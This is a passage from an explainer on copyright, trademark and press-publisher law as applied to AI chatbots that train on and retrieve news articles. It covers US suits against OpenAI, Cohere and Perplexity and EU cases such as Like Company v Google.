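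The ruling alarmed the law professor Matthew Sag. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, he reads it as suggesting that short summaries of popular fiction very likely infringe unless fair use protects them, which would put thousands of Wikipedia's plot summaries in doubt. His worry is reasonable, although Stein had not yet considered fair use, and an encyclopedia that summarises a novel to discuss it would have a good defence.

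Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, Forbes and the Atlantic, are suing Cohere. Judge Colleen McMahon agreed that Cohere could republish the "underlying facts" in their articles. But according to *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025), the publishers had given enough examples of its chatbot, Command, copying and pasting their work to raise a question for a jury. McMahon also found that the publishers had adequately alleged that Cohere knew, or should have known, about infringement through its products.

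The rulings are largely consistent. A summary that retells the events Martin invented may take his expression even if every word is new, while a summary of the Courier's story infringes only if it takes enough of the paper's wording, or of the way it selected and arranged the facts. The bullet points Stein considered did not take enough of either, but the Cohere publishers say that Command's summaries did. All three rulings came before the judges had heard evidence, so none found that a company had infringed.

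The Second Circuit's decision in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) gives a better idea of how close a news summary can get to the original without infringing. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. Most of those in dispute infringed because they were close translations that kept the articles' structure and much of their phrasing. OpenAI correctly cites the case for the rule that anyone may restate facts, but the court ruled against Comline over its abstracts.

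Suppose a chatbot rewrote the Courier's sentence as "For almost a year, the water office hid the lead results in a locked drawer while pupils at 14 schools drank water it knew was unsafe." The chatbot would have changed many of the words but kept the contrast between the drawer and the children. One such sentence is probably too little to infringe, but thirty in the Courier's order would look much like the Comline abstracts. The risk is probably greatest with long features, because the reporter makes more choices about scenes and structure than in a short report.

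### Does failing to block a crawler give permission?

OpenAI also argues that, even if Browse isn't fair use, the publishers gave it an implied licence by not blocking its software. An implied licence is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. The argument depends on the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for Browse, and says it will obey robots.txt |
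| April 1, 2023 | Times employees discuss the announcement, nine days after it |
| December 27, 2023 | The Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft |
| January 2024 | The Intercept blocks OpenAI's agent |
| April 2024 | The Times sets its servers to refuse ChatGPT-User's requests |

A robots.txt file lists which pages named crawlers may fetch, and two lines in it would have turned ChatGPT-User away. OpenAI says the Times waited nearly a year before adding them. The public version of the brief redacts most of the other publishers' dates. OpenAI also notes that the publishers run their own web scrapers, and cites research showing that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023.

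The main precedent is *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, put stories on a website knowing that Google would store copies, and chose not to use a tag that would have prevented it. The Nevada court treated his choice as permission. The Times similarly knew about OpenAI's agent and how to stop it.

The publishers can answer with *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), from the same court as their own case. Meltwater crawled news sites and sold its subscribers excerpts of stories that matched their search terms. Judge Denise Cote rejected its fair use defence and its claim of an implied licence. Accepting an implied licence would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing copying they had never agreed to. She also assumed that robots.txt did not distinguish between uses of a page, so a publisher that left its site open to crawlers had not approved everything they might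 do.

OpenAI replies that Cote made this assumption only because Meltwater had offered no expert evidence about robots.txt. OpenAI uses separate agents for separate purposes, so a publisher can block the training crawler and admit the browsing one. This makes OpenAI's position better than Meltwater's, but it doesn't answer Cote's concern about treating silence as consent.

The Times also spent months of 2023 negotiating with OpenAI over payment, and on these dates it seems to have sued before it blocked the agent. OpenAI could hardly have inferred consent after the suit. Its argument that the Times consented is more plausible for the period before, though a publisher asking to be paid is not obviously offering its work for free.

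This defence also conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's figure for snippets. If over 96% of the disputed copies came from Bing's search results, blocking ChatGPT-User would presumably not have prevented them, because that agent never visited the publishers' pages. The publishers' failure to block it is therefore poor evidence that they agreed to those copies.

Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the implied licence would cover only copies made before each publisher blocked the agent, and OpenAI would still have to rely on fair use for later copies.

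### A newspaper's name on invented text

Trademark law can help a publisher when a chatbot credits it with something it never published. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York let the Daily News group pursue claims for trademark dilution, the weakening or tarnishing of a famous name. One of the group's examples is a ChatGPT answer that credited the Denver Post with publishing research on smoking as a cure for asthma.

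Federal dilution law protects only names that are famous among consumers across the country, and Stein found that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that theirs were. He also rejected Microsoft's argument that New York's dilution law interferes unconstitutionally with trade between states. The state law doesn't require national fame, so it could matter more to a paper like the Courier, which few people outside its city would recognise.

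The publishers suing Cohere make similar claims, and McMahon let those proceed as well. In their complaint, they describe an article that Command attributed to the Guardian and that confused the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

Trademark law is far less useful to a newspaper when a chatbot leaves out the paper's name. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on misstating the origin of goods covers who made the goods, not who wrote the words or had the ideas in them. So a newspaper might have a claim if a chatbot put the paper's name on an invented story, but probably not if the chatbot credited the paper's investigation to another paper.

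### Hot news

The legal claim closest to a complaint about plagiarised reporting is "hot news" misappropriation, which comes from *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). International News Service took facts from the AP's early editions and bulletin boards and sent them to its own newspapers, some of which could print them at the same time as the AP's members. The Supreme Court held that this was unfair competition, even though nobody could own the facts.

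Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have decided the case on attribution. He thought the wrong was International News Service's implication that it had gathered the news itself, and that it should have to name the AP if it used the material within a certain number of hours. Under his approach, which did not become law, a chatbot could have avoided liability by clearly naming the Courier while the story was fresh.

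Courts have since greatly narrowed the claim, because federal copyright law overrides most state rules that protect the same material. In New York, the claim now covers only time-sensitive facts that a direct competitor takes without doing the work of gathering them. In 2011 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by investment banks against a website that reported their stock recommendations, partly because the site attributed each recommendation to the bank that made it.

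Stein dismissed the hot news claims against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025, also with prejudice. The claims covered the publishers' journalism and the product recommendations of Wirecutter, the Times's review site. Unless an appeals court revives those claims, the publishers have no claim in this case for the use of their facts alone, however recent.

### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity built its business on retrieval, so the suits against it test that practice more directly than the case against OpenAI does. Steve Kramarsky, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Perplexity's "whole shtick" is letting people "skip the click". Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. In August 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss their case or move it to California. The ruling was about where the case belonged and did not address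 copyright.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. Their complaint includes an answer that defined "plagiarize" in the same words as Merriam-Webster's dictionary. The Chicago Tribune and the Times followed in December, and CNN has sued as well. At the end of 2025, Tobitt's list of AI copyright rulings included no fair use decision in any of these suits.

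Perplexity asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss some of the Times's and the Tribune's claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), the company argues that users' queries produced the infringing answers, not any "volitional conduct" of its own. It also calls the queries "highly atypical" and driven by litigation, which implies that the newspapers had to use unusual queries to get copied text.

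The argument has a basis in Second Circuit law. In 2008 the court held that customers of the cable company Cablevision, not Cablevision, made the copies when they recorded programmes on its remote servers. But those customers chose which programme to record, whereas someone who asks Perplexity about lead in school water doesn't choose the Courier's article or decide how much of its wording to repeat. The argument can also at most excuse the answers, not the earlier copying of the pages by Perplexity's own software.

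A 2026 Supreme Court ruling made this question more important. In a case about the internet provider Cox, the Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, as shown by encouraging infringement or tailoring the service to it. Knowing that users infringe is not enough. Microsoft (2026) notes in a brief that Stein applied the ruling on August 6, dismissing the Times's and the Daily News group's claims that the companies had materially contributed to others' infringement. So if courts decided that the user makes the copy in a chatbot's answer, a newspaper would often have no claim against the company over that answer.

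The publishers in the OpenAI case have some evidence that might meet the new test. PPC Land reports that they list tools built by outside developers on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall", "Remove Paywall" and "NYTimesGPT". The names suggest what the developers intended, but the publishers would still have to show that OpenAI shared that intention.

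## US law on removing bylines and copyright notices

US law gives journalists no general right to credit for their work. Congress has given such a right only to the makers of certain visual art, such as paintings and sculptures, and *Dastar* ruled out most claims for credit under trademark law. For news articles, the closest substitute is section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It bans some removals of copyright management information (CMI), such as an author's name or a copyright notice. Several news publishers accuse OpenAI of removing that information from articles before training on them. On December 4, 2026, a federal appeals court revived one of their suits, which a judge had dismissed two years earlier.

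### What a publisher has to prove

Suppose OpenAI's software turned the Harbour Courier's story about the lead tests into plain text for training. To win a claim over the missing byline, the Courier would have to prove four things:

1. The article carried CMI. The statute covers the title, the author, the copyright owner and the terms of use, so long as they accompany copies of the work. The Courier's headline, byline and copyright notice should all qualify.
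2. OpenAI removed or altered that information without authority from the Courier or from the law.
3. It did so intentionally.
4. It knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

The last requirement is usually the hardest to meet. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), CoreLogic's software for property listings had removed data embedded in photographers' pictures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for CoreLogic because the photographers had shown only that someone might exploit the missing data, and had no evidence that the company had reason to expect this.

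Section 1202(b) is therefore much narrower than a newsroom's rule on credit. A chatbot that reports the Courier's facts in its own words, without naming the paper, has not removed a byline from a copy of the article. If it credits the Daily Ledger instead, the relevant provision is section 1202(a), which bans false copyright management information. But section 1202(a) applies only to someone who knows the information is false and intends to help or hide infringement, so a chatbot's mistake would rarely violate it.

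### Why the damages matter

For each violation of section 1202, a publisher can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 without proving that it lost any money. If OpenAI stripped the CMI from 100,000 Courier articles and each one counted as a violation, the range would be:

100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

100,000 × $25,000 = $2.5 billion

At $750 per work, the usual minimum for ordinary infringement would be at most $75 million for the same archive.

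The total depends on what counts as a violation. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania treated the AP's distribution of a photograph to its many subscribers as a single violation. OpenAI could similarly argue that running a script over a whole archive was one act, which would reduce the maximum from $2.5 billion to $25,000. The Courier would reply that the script removed 100,000 separate bylines. A judge can also reduce the award if the company proves it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

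Section 1202 also appeals to online publishers because it doesn't make damages depend on registration, and courts have generally allowed claims over unregistered works. For an infringement claim, the owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing, and registering late generally rules out statutory damages for copying that had already begun. Raw Story (2026) publishes 40 to 60 original articles a day. At the standard fee of $65, registering 50 articles a day one by one would cost about $1.2 million a year. The Copyright Office introduced a much cheaper monthly registration for news websites in 2024, but by then OpenAI had already trained several models.

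This probably explains why Raw Story and AlterNet did not sue for infringement. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) notes that they relied only on the removal of copyright management information (CMI).

### Missing from the training data or from the answer

Publishers and programmers have argued two theories of how an AI company violates section 1202(b). Under the input theory, the company removes copyright management information (CMI) when it extracts text from web pages to build a training set. Under the output theory, the company removes CMI when its trained model reproduces a work without the author's name or copyright notice.

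The output theory relies on answers that anyone can see, but a byline missing from an answer does not show who removed it or when. The model may have copied a passage from the middle of an article, where there was no byline to remove. The AI company holds most of the evidence for the input theory. Raw Story and AlterNet had only "approximations" of OpenAI's training sets, according to Patently-O, and inferred the rest from the lack of CMI in ChatGPT's answers.

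The Ninth Circuit rejected the output theory on September 16, 2026, in a case about computer code. Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) concerns Codex and GitHub Copilot, two programming tools that OpenAI helped develop. (GitHub Copilot is a different product from Microsoft's chatbot.) The plaintiffs had published code under licences that let others reuse it, often only if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. They gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without that information.

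The court first held that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. It then ruled against them on the meaning of "remove", reasoning that the tools "create new works that never contained that information" rather than take CMI off an existing copy of a work. The court refused to consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Their breach-of-contract claims, based on the licences, were not part of the appeal.

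The reasoning fits the statute's wording, because someone who recites a newspaper article from memory without the reporter's name has omitted the name but hasn't removed it from anything. The result is still harsh for authors, since readers see the same verbatim copy without a notice whether a person cut the notice off or a model never wrote it.

The ruling may not protect answers that use retrieval. When Microsoft's chatbot allegedly displayed a whole Chicago Tribune article, its software presumably started from a stored copy of the page. If that copy had a byline and the answer did not, it would be more natural to say that the software "removed" the byline. The decision also doesn't bind the courts in New York, where the news publishers' main claims concern training data.

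### Raw Story and the question of injury

To sue in US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be at risk of, a concrete injury, and a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages over the false alerts, because the bureau had sent only their reports to businesses. No outsider had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files.

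Judge Colleen McMahon took a similar approach when she dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's suit in November 2024. Thomson Reuters' *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) quotes her as saying that the "mere removal of identifying information from a copyrighted work", without dissemination, was not a traditional harm. The publishers hadn't shown that ChatGPT had ever reproduced their articles without CMI, or that there was a substantial risk it would. She also refused to let them rewrite their complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024).

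Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court reached the opposite conclusion about The Intercept's suit. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that he held that removing CMI threatened "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". Copyright owners have long been able to sue over copies that nobody else has seen, so if removing CMI is a similar wrong, The Intercept did not have to show that ChatGPT had published its articles.

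In April 2025, Raw Story (2025) asked the court to reopen its final order, pointing out that every other plaintiff in the combined litigation had survived a challenge to its standing on this claim. Judge Stein refused in June. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re* (2025) explains that he did not consider the conflict between the rulings an "extraordinary circumstance", which Raw Story needed to show.

The Second Circuit heard the appeal in March 2026. According to Keller's *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (2026), one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't say whether the company's system had copied the articles while allegedly removing their copyright management information.

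The court ruled two to one for the publishers on December 4, according to Faisal's *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the way OpenAI allegedly removed the CMI involved making unauthorised copies of the articles. Unauthorised copying is a traditional copyright injury, so the publishers did not have to show that anyone had seen the copies. The court left the broader question, whether removing CMI is an injury on its own, "for another day".

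Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the CMI had stayed attached. His objection is serious because even if OpenAI's script had kept every byline, it would still have saved a second copy of each article, and the publishers would still have received no payment. The majority therefore let the publishers sue because of an injury, copying, that their only legal claim does not directly cover. In the majority's favor, the complaint describes removal and copying as a single process, and courts do not normally ask whether a defendant could have caused the same injury lawfully or by some other route.

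Both appeals courts have now found that plaintiffs can sue over missing CMI, but for different reasons. The Ninth Circuit relied on the risk that a tool would reproduce the programmers' code, while the Second Circuit relied on copying that took place before training. The Second Circuit's reason is more useful to news publishers in New York because it does not depend on how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

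The Second Circuit sent the case back with instructions to let the publishers amend their complaint. It did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

### How the other news publishers fared

A publisher with standing must still describe a violation. In April 2025, the Southern District of New York let the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue claims that OpenAI had removed CMI, but dismissed the Times's similar claim. All of them alleged that OpenAI had trained the same models on their articles, so the rulings probably differed because of how each publisher described the removal in its complaint. The Center, for example, had named the two extraction programs it believed OpenAI had used.

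Ziff Davis also alleged that the training copies of its articles lacked copyright management information (CMI), and Judge Stein let that claim go ahead in December 2025 (Barry Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025).

| Publisher | Claim that OpenAI removed CMI |
|---|---|
| The Intercept | Rakoff let it go ahead |
| The New York Times | Stein dismissed it in April 2025 |
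| Daily News group | Stein let it go ahead in April 2025 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Stein let it go ahead in April 2025 |
| Ziff Davis | Stein let it go ahead in December 2025 |
| Raw Story and AlterNet | McMahon dismissed it in November 2024; the Second Circuit revived it in December 2026 |

Rakoff dismissed The Intercept's claims against Microsoft and a separate claim that OpenAI had distributed articles knowing that their copyright management information was missing. The distribution claim, under section 1202(b)(3), required facts showing that copies had left OpenAI, whereas a removal claim can succeed even if the copies stay on the company's servers.

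At this stage, the judges had to assume that the publishers' factual allegations were true. OpenAI's September 2026 motion for summary judgment concerns whether the publishers have evidence for those allegations.

### Was the removal an accident?

OpenAI first argues that its software was searching for useful text and that any loss of notices was a side effect, PPC Land reports. The company cites two 2026 decisions, *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, from the Second Circuit, and *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms*, to argue that a uniform process that incidentally drops copyright management information does not violate the statute.

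The same scripts also processed recipes, government notices and blog posts. This is strong evidence against a plan to hide the Courier's authorship, because a company that wanted to disguise its use of newspapers would have had little reason to treat other text the same way.

It is weaker evidence that the removal was unintentional. Someone who chooses a program knowing that it deletes bylines arguably intends the deletion, even if they want only the text. OpenAI has said that bylines are not useful for training, which sounds more like a reason for leaving them out than an accident. The Center alleges that OpenAI chose not to extract authors and titles, which, if true, would also suggest that the removal was deliberate. But the motive it alleges, keeping the output of two programs consistent, has nothing to do with concealing infringement.

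*McGucken* also involved a different kind of business. Shutterstock, a stock photography agency, processes pictures uploaded by its contributors, and a photographer sued it after other people uploaded his work. OpenAI chose which web pages to copy, so it may have had more reason to know that it was using other people's articles without permission. Whether that use was infringement is a separate question, and OpenAI's next argument depends on the answer.

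### Can removal for a fair use break the law?

OpenAI argues that if training on news is fair use, removing copyright management information (CMI) to prepare the articles cannot have enabled or concealed an infringement, because there was none. Judge Chhabria accepted this reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. He had earlier let a CMI claim proceed because Meta might have stripped notices from books to keep its model from revealing what it was trained on. After finding that the training was fair use, he rejected the claim regardless of Meta's motive.

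The argument is logically sound for training. But the publishers also accuse OpenAI of infringement in how it obtained the articles and in what ChatGPT displays. If Judge Stein found the training fair but some of the outputs infringing, the publishers could still argue that OpenAI had reason to know that missing notices would help hide the infringement in those outputs. They would need evidence connecting the missing notices to the outputs, and regurgitation is rare in the logs.

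The publishers also dispute the premise, arguing in their October opposition that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, according to PayAuthors. If Stein agrees about training, this defence largely fails, but the publishers would still have to prove what OpenAI knew. Even if OpenAI's use of an article was unfair, removing the byline did not necessarily help the company make that use or hide it.

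### Did missing notices hide anything from readers?

OpenAI also relies on the 68 alleged cases of regurgitation that the two sides' experts found in 108 million conversations. OpenAI says a reader could have told where the text came from in 63 of them, or 93%. The other five amount to one in 21.6 million conversations.

If the count is right, missing notices rarely misled ChatGPT users, at least in the conversations the experts searched. A user who asks for a passage from a named article already knows the source. However, that user might post the passage online, where other readers would not have that information.

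A bigger limitation of the figure as a defence to the input theory is that it comes from conversations that took place after training. Liability under section 1202(b) depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, when it removed the CMI, and later conversations are only indirect evidence of that. They also don't show whether the removal helped to conceal OpenAI's own copying from the publishers.

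The publishers could argue that removing the copyright notices made the copying harder to detect, since an investigator who searched the training data for "© Harbour Courier" would find nothing. The publishers' experts had to compare the wording of millions of articles instead. But OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't have seen the notices even if they had remained. The removal mattered mainly after the court ordered OpenAI to let the publishers inspect the data.

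A more direct argument for concealment is that ChatGPT would have reproduced bylines and copyright notices in its outputs if OpenAI had left them in the training data. The research on source labels gives that claim only limited support, and the claim matters less if readers could identify the source anyway.

### What remains for trial

Stein could reject the removal claims without a trial if he finds the training fair and sees no evidence that the missing CMI helped hide other infringements. The claims could go to trial if he finds the training unfair, or thinks a jury could infer that OpenAI knew the removal would conceal infringing answers. Judges often leave questions about intent and knowledge to juries. At trial, OpenAI's internal messages about choosing its extractors could matter more than the design of the software, because they might show whether anyone discussed bylines or copyright.

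Raw Story and AlterNet are further behind because they still have to file an amended complaint and obtain evidence of what OpenAI's scripts did to their articles. A ruling that training is fair use could also hurt them more than the Times, which has claims for copying at several other stages. After such a ruling, unless they add new claims, they would have to identify another infringement that the missing bylines helped enable or conceal.

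## Copyright rules for AI and news in Europe and elsewhere

European copyright law deals with credit more directly than US law does. Anyone who relies on the right to quote must normally name the source, and authors have a right to be named. The European Union has a fixed list of exceptions instead of a general fair use defence. It also gives press publishers a right separate from copyright, and the EU's highest court is now considering that right in a case about Google's chatbot.

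### The mining exception and the press publishers' right

Both rules come from a 2019 directive. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that produces information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Companies can do this for profit and without paying. However, a rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right, and for public web pages the reservation should be machine-readable. (Research organisations have a separate exception with no opt-out.)

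In the United States, a judge may decide whether copying was fair years after a company has done it. Under Article 4, the legality of copying depends largely on whether the publisher had already objected in the proper form. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the Article 4 approach balanced but says it needs clear criteria for when an objection is valid.

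The exception covers copying for analysis, not showing the copied text to the public. It could therefore permit training a model on the Harbour Courier's story about the lead tests, but not giving an answer that repeats the story.

Article 15 creates the press publishers' right, which lets news publishers control the copying and display of their publications by online services for two years, counted from the January after publication. It doesn't cover links, individual words, the facts in a story or "very short extracts", and the directive sets no length for these extracts.

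If the Courier were published in an EU city, a chatbot would probably need the paper's permission to repeat the first six paragraphs of its story. It would not need permission to link to the story or to say "City officials withheld lead test results for 14 schools for 11 months." The Courier's 26-word sentence about the locked drawer is a harder case, because a court might consider it a very short extract. The Courier could still rely on ordinary copyright. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

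The two-year limit makes Article 15 far more useful against retrieval than against training. Most of the New York Times articles in the American case are so old that the right would have expired long ago even if it had existed when they came out.

### Quotations and authors' names

A company whose chatbot repeats protected wording could try to rely on the EU's quotation exception. The exception allows quotation from published works for purposes such as criticism or review, but only as much as the purpose requires. The person quoting must name the source, including the author, unless that is impossible. An answer that copied the Courier's paragraphs without credit would fail this condition.

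Naming the Courier might not be enough either. In *Spiegel Online* (2019), the Court of Justice held that someone who quotes a work must connect it closely with their own reflections. A chatbot that answers a question by pasting in six paragraphs has hardly done that. It would have a better argument if it quoted a sentence and compared it with the city's denial.

The words "unless that is impossible" could matter a lot when a model answers from memory, because a company might argue that it cannot name a source if the weights contain no record of one. A court might be unsympathetic if the company's own software had removed the byline. With retrieval, the software can at least name the newspaper. In *Painer* (2011), a case about a photograph released by police, the Court accepted that naming the source alone could be enough if the earlier release had left out the photographer's name.

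Authors also have moral rights, which protect their personal connection to a work and are separate from the right to be paid for it. The Berne Convention, a treaty that covers most of the world, requires members to let authors claim authorship. The EU leaves the details to national law, and France and Germany protect this right strongly. The right belongs to the reporter who wrote the story, not the newspaper, and it applies to the article rather than the facts in it. The Courier's reporter could object to six paragraphs copied without a byline, but probably not to a one-sentence paraphrase.

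### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice began with an article on a free, ad-funded website about Lake Balaton, run by the Hungarian publisher Like Company. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool that was 5 metres deep throughout would hold 1,875 cubic metres, so the invented figures don't even fit together.)

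Like Company sued Google in Budapest over conduct between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in the articles. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In two of them, it asked whether training a model on press publications counts as reproducing them and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception allows it. In the other two, it asked whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce those publications or make them available to the public.

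At the hearing on March 10, 2026, Judge Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google accepted that a model might memorise text. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer conceded this can't be completely ruled out with statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced the articles in this case.

Legal scholars disagreed about the case. In the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training is not reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may be, and that AI answers may also infringe copyright. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) calls the reference "problematic" and urges the Court to be cautious.

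### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on November 3. It does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) begins with the two training questions. Szpunar considers them hypothetical and advises the Court not to answer them. Nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and Szpunar does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. If the Court agreed that training is not an online use, Article 15 would not help publishers against it, and they would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

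Szpunar still gives a partly provisional view in case the judges want one. He thinks that training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally allows it. Under the limits Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*, the developer must not use obviously illegal sources or get around technical protections, and must respect valid opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out, and possibly a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

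On the two questions about answers, Szpunar sides partly with publishers. Retrieving an article to answer a question is an online use, so Article 15 applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, explains that whether the chatbot has reproduced the article depends on two things:

- **Access:** whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around a paywall or another effective technical barrier.
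- **Expression:** whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Rijo and other commentators read the opinion to mean that either is enough. A chatbot that got around the Courier's paywall could therefore infringe even if its answer contained only facts. If the article was free to read, the Courier would have to show that the answer copied its way of telling the story.

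Under the expression test, losing a reader who wanted only the facts doesn't count. Rewording doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a close rewrite like the abstracts in the *Comline* case might still be recognisable.

Making a publication available to the public is a separate infringement. In Szpunar's view, this generally happens when an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it, so a single recognisable instance would presumably not be enough.

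Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them. This test is less favourable to AI companies than Perplexity's argument in New York that its users cause any copying. It also gives companies a reason to invest in filters, since good ones could protect them from liability.

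Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to crawlers have implicitly agreed to their use, but Szpunar rejects this. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search results. Leaving articles open is therefore weak evidence of consent. In New York, OpenAI makes a similar argument about Browse, and it could answer this objection by saying that publishers can block its agents without disappearing from Google.

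Like Company may still lose. Szpunar thinks its example does not appear to meet the test and that Google seems to have taken appropriate measures. Much of Gemini's answer was invented, so it copied little of the article's expression. That result would make sense for a right against copying, but the website would have no remedy under that right if readers blamed it for Gemini's false statements.

Schrepel mainly disputes Szpunar's claim that his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. He also counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. His objection about bargaining power seems fair for Google, whose position competition authorities are examining separately.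 It applies less to a chatbot company with no search engine, or to a newspaper with an exclusive that nobody else can match.

### What Italy may make platforms pay

Publishers' right to refuse helps them in negotiations only if they can exercise it. Italy has tried to help by having its communications regulator, AGCOM, set "fair compensation" when a publisher and an online platform cannot agree. Meta challenged the scheme, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows it.

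On May 12, 2026 the Court ruled in *Meta* (C-797/23) that such a scheme may be lawful, subject to two conditions that Rosati (2026) stresses in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*. Publishers must keep the power to prohibit uses of their work, so a country cannot replace that power with "a mere right to compensation". A platform owes nothing if it neither uses press publications nor intends to.

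The same applies to the platform's other duties under the Italian law, such as providing data and not making articles less visible during negotiations. The Italian court must now decide whether it can interpret the law in line with these limits.

The ruling does not address whether a trained model is a copy, but it matters for AI companies because retrieval clearly involves using articles, at least if the Court follows Szpunar. The ruling limits what member states can do under the current directive, which already allows mining without consent unless the rights holder opts out. EU lawmakers could still change the directive, within the limits of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Rosati therefore goes somewhat too far in concluding that proposals to let companies train without consent, in return for payment, have no legal foundation.

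### Is a trained model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of an article, a publisher may be able to sue over the model even if no user sees the text. Two courts reached different conclusions within eight days in November 2025.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce recognisable lyrics that were too long to plausibly be a coincidence. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction, even though the weights store the words only as probabilities. The mining exception could cover copies made to assemble and analyse training data, but not this lasting copy in the model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

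In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability was distributing an "infringing copy" by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

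The rulings are more consistent than they seem. The Munich court had evidence that the model output particular texts almost intact, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the weights held no copies of the photographs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract" that work. That test could explain both results. Lemley and Cooper consider it unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current US law.

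A Munich court would probably want evidence about the particular article a newspaper sues over. A widely reprinted agency story would therefore be a more promising test case than the Courier's exclusive, because a model is more likely to reproduce it. If the Court of Justice declines to answer the training questions in *Like Company*, it will leave the status of trained models for a later case.

### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

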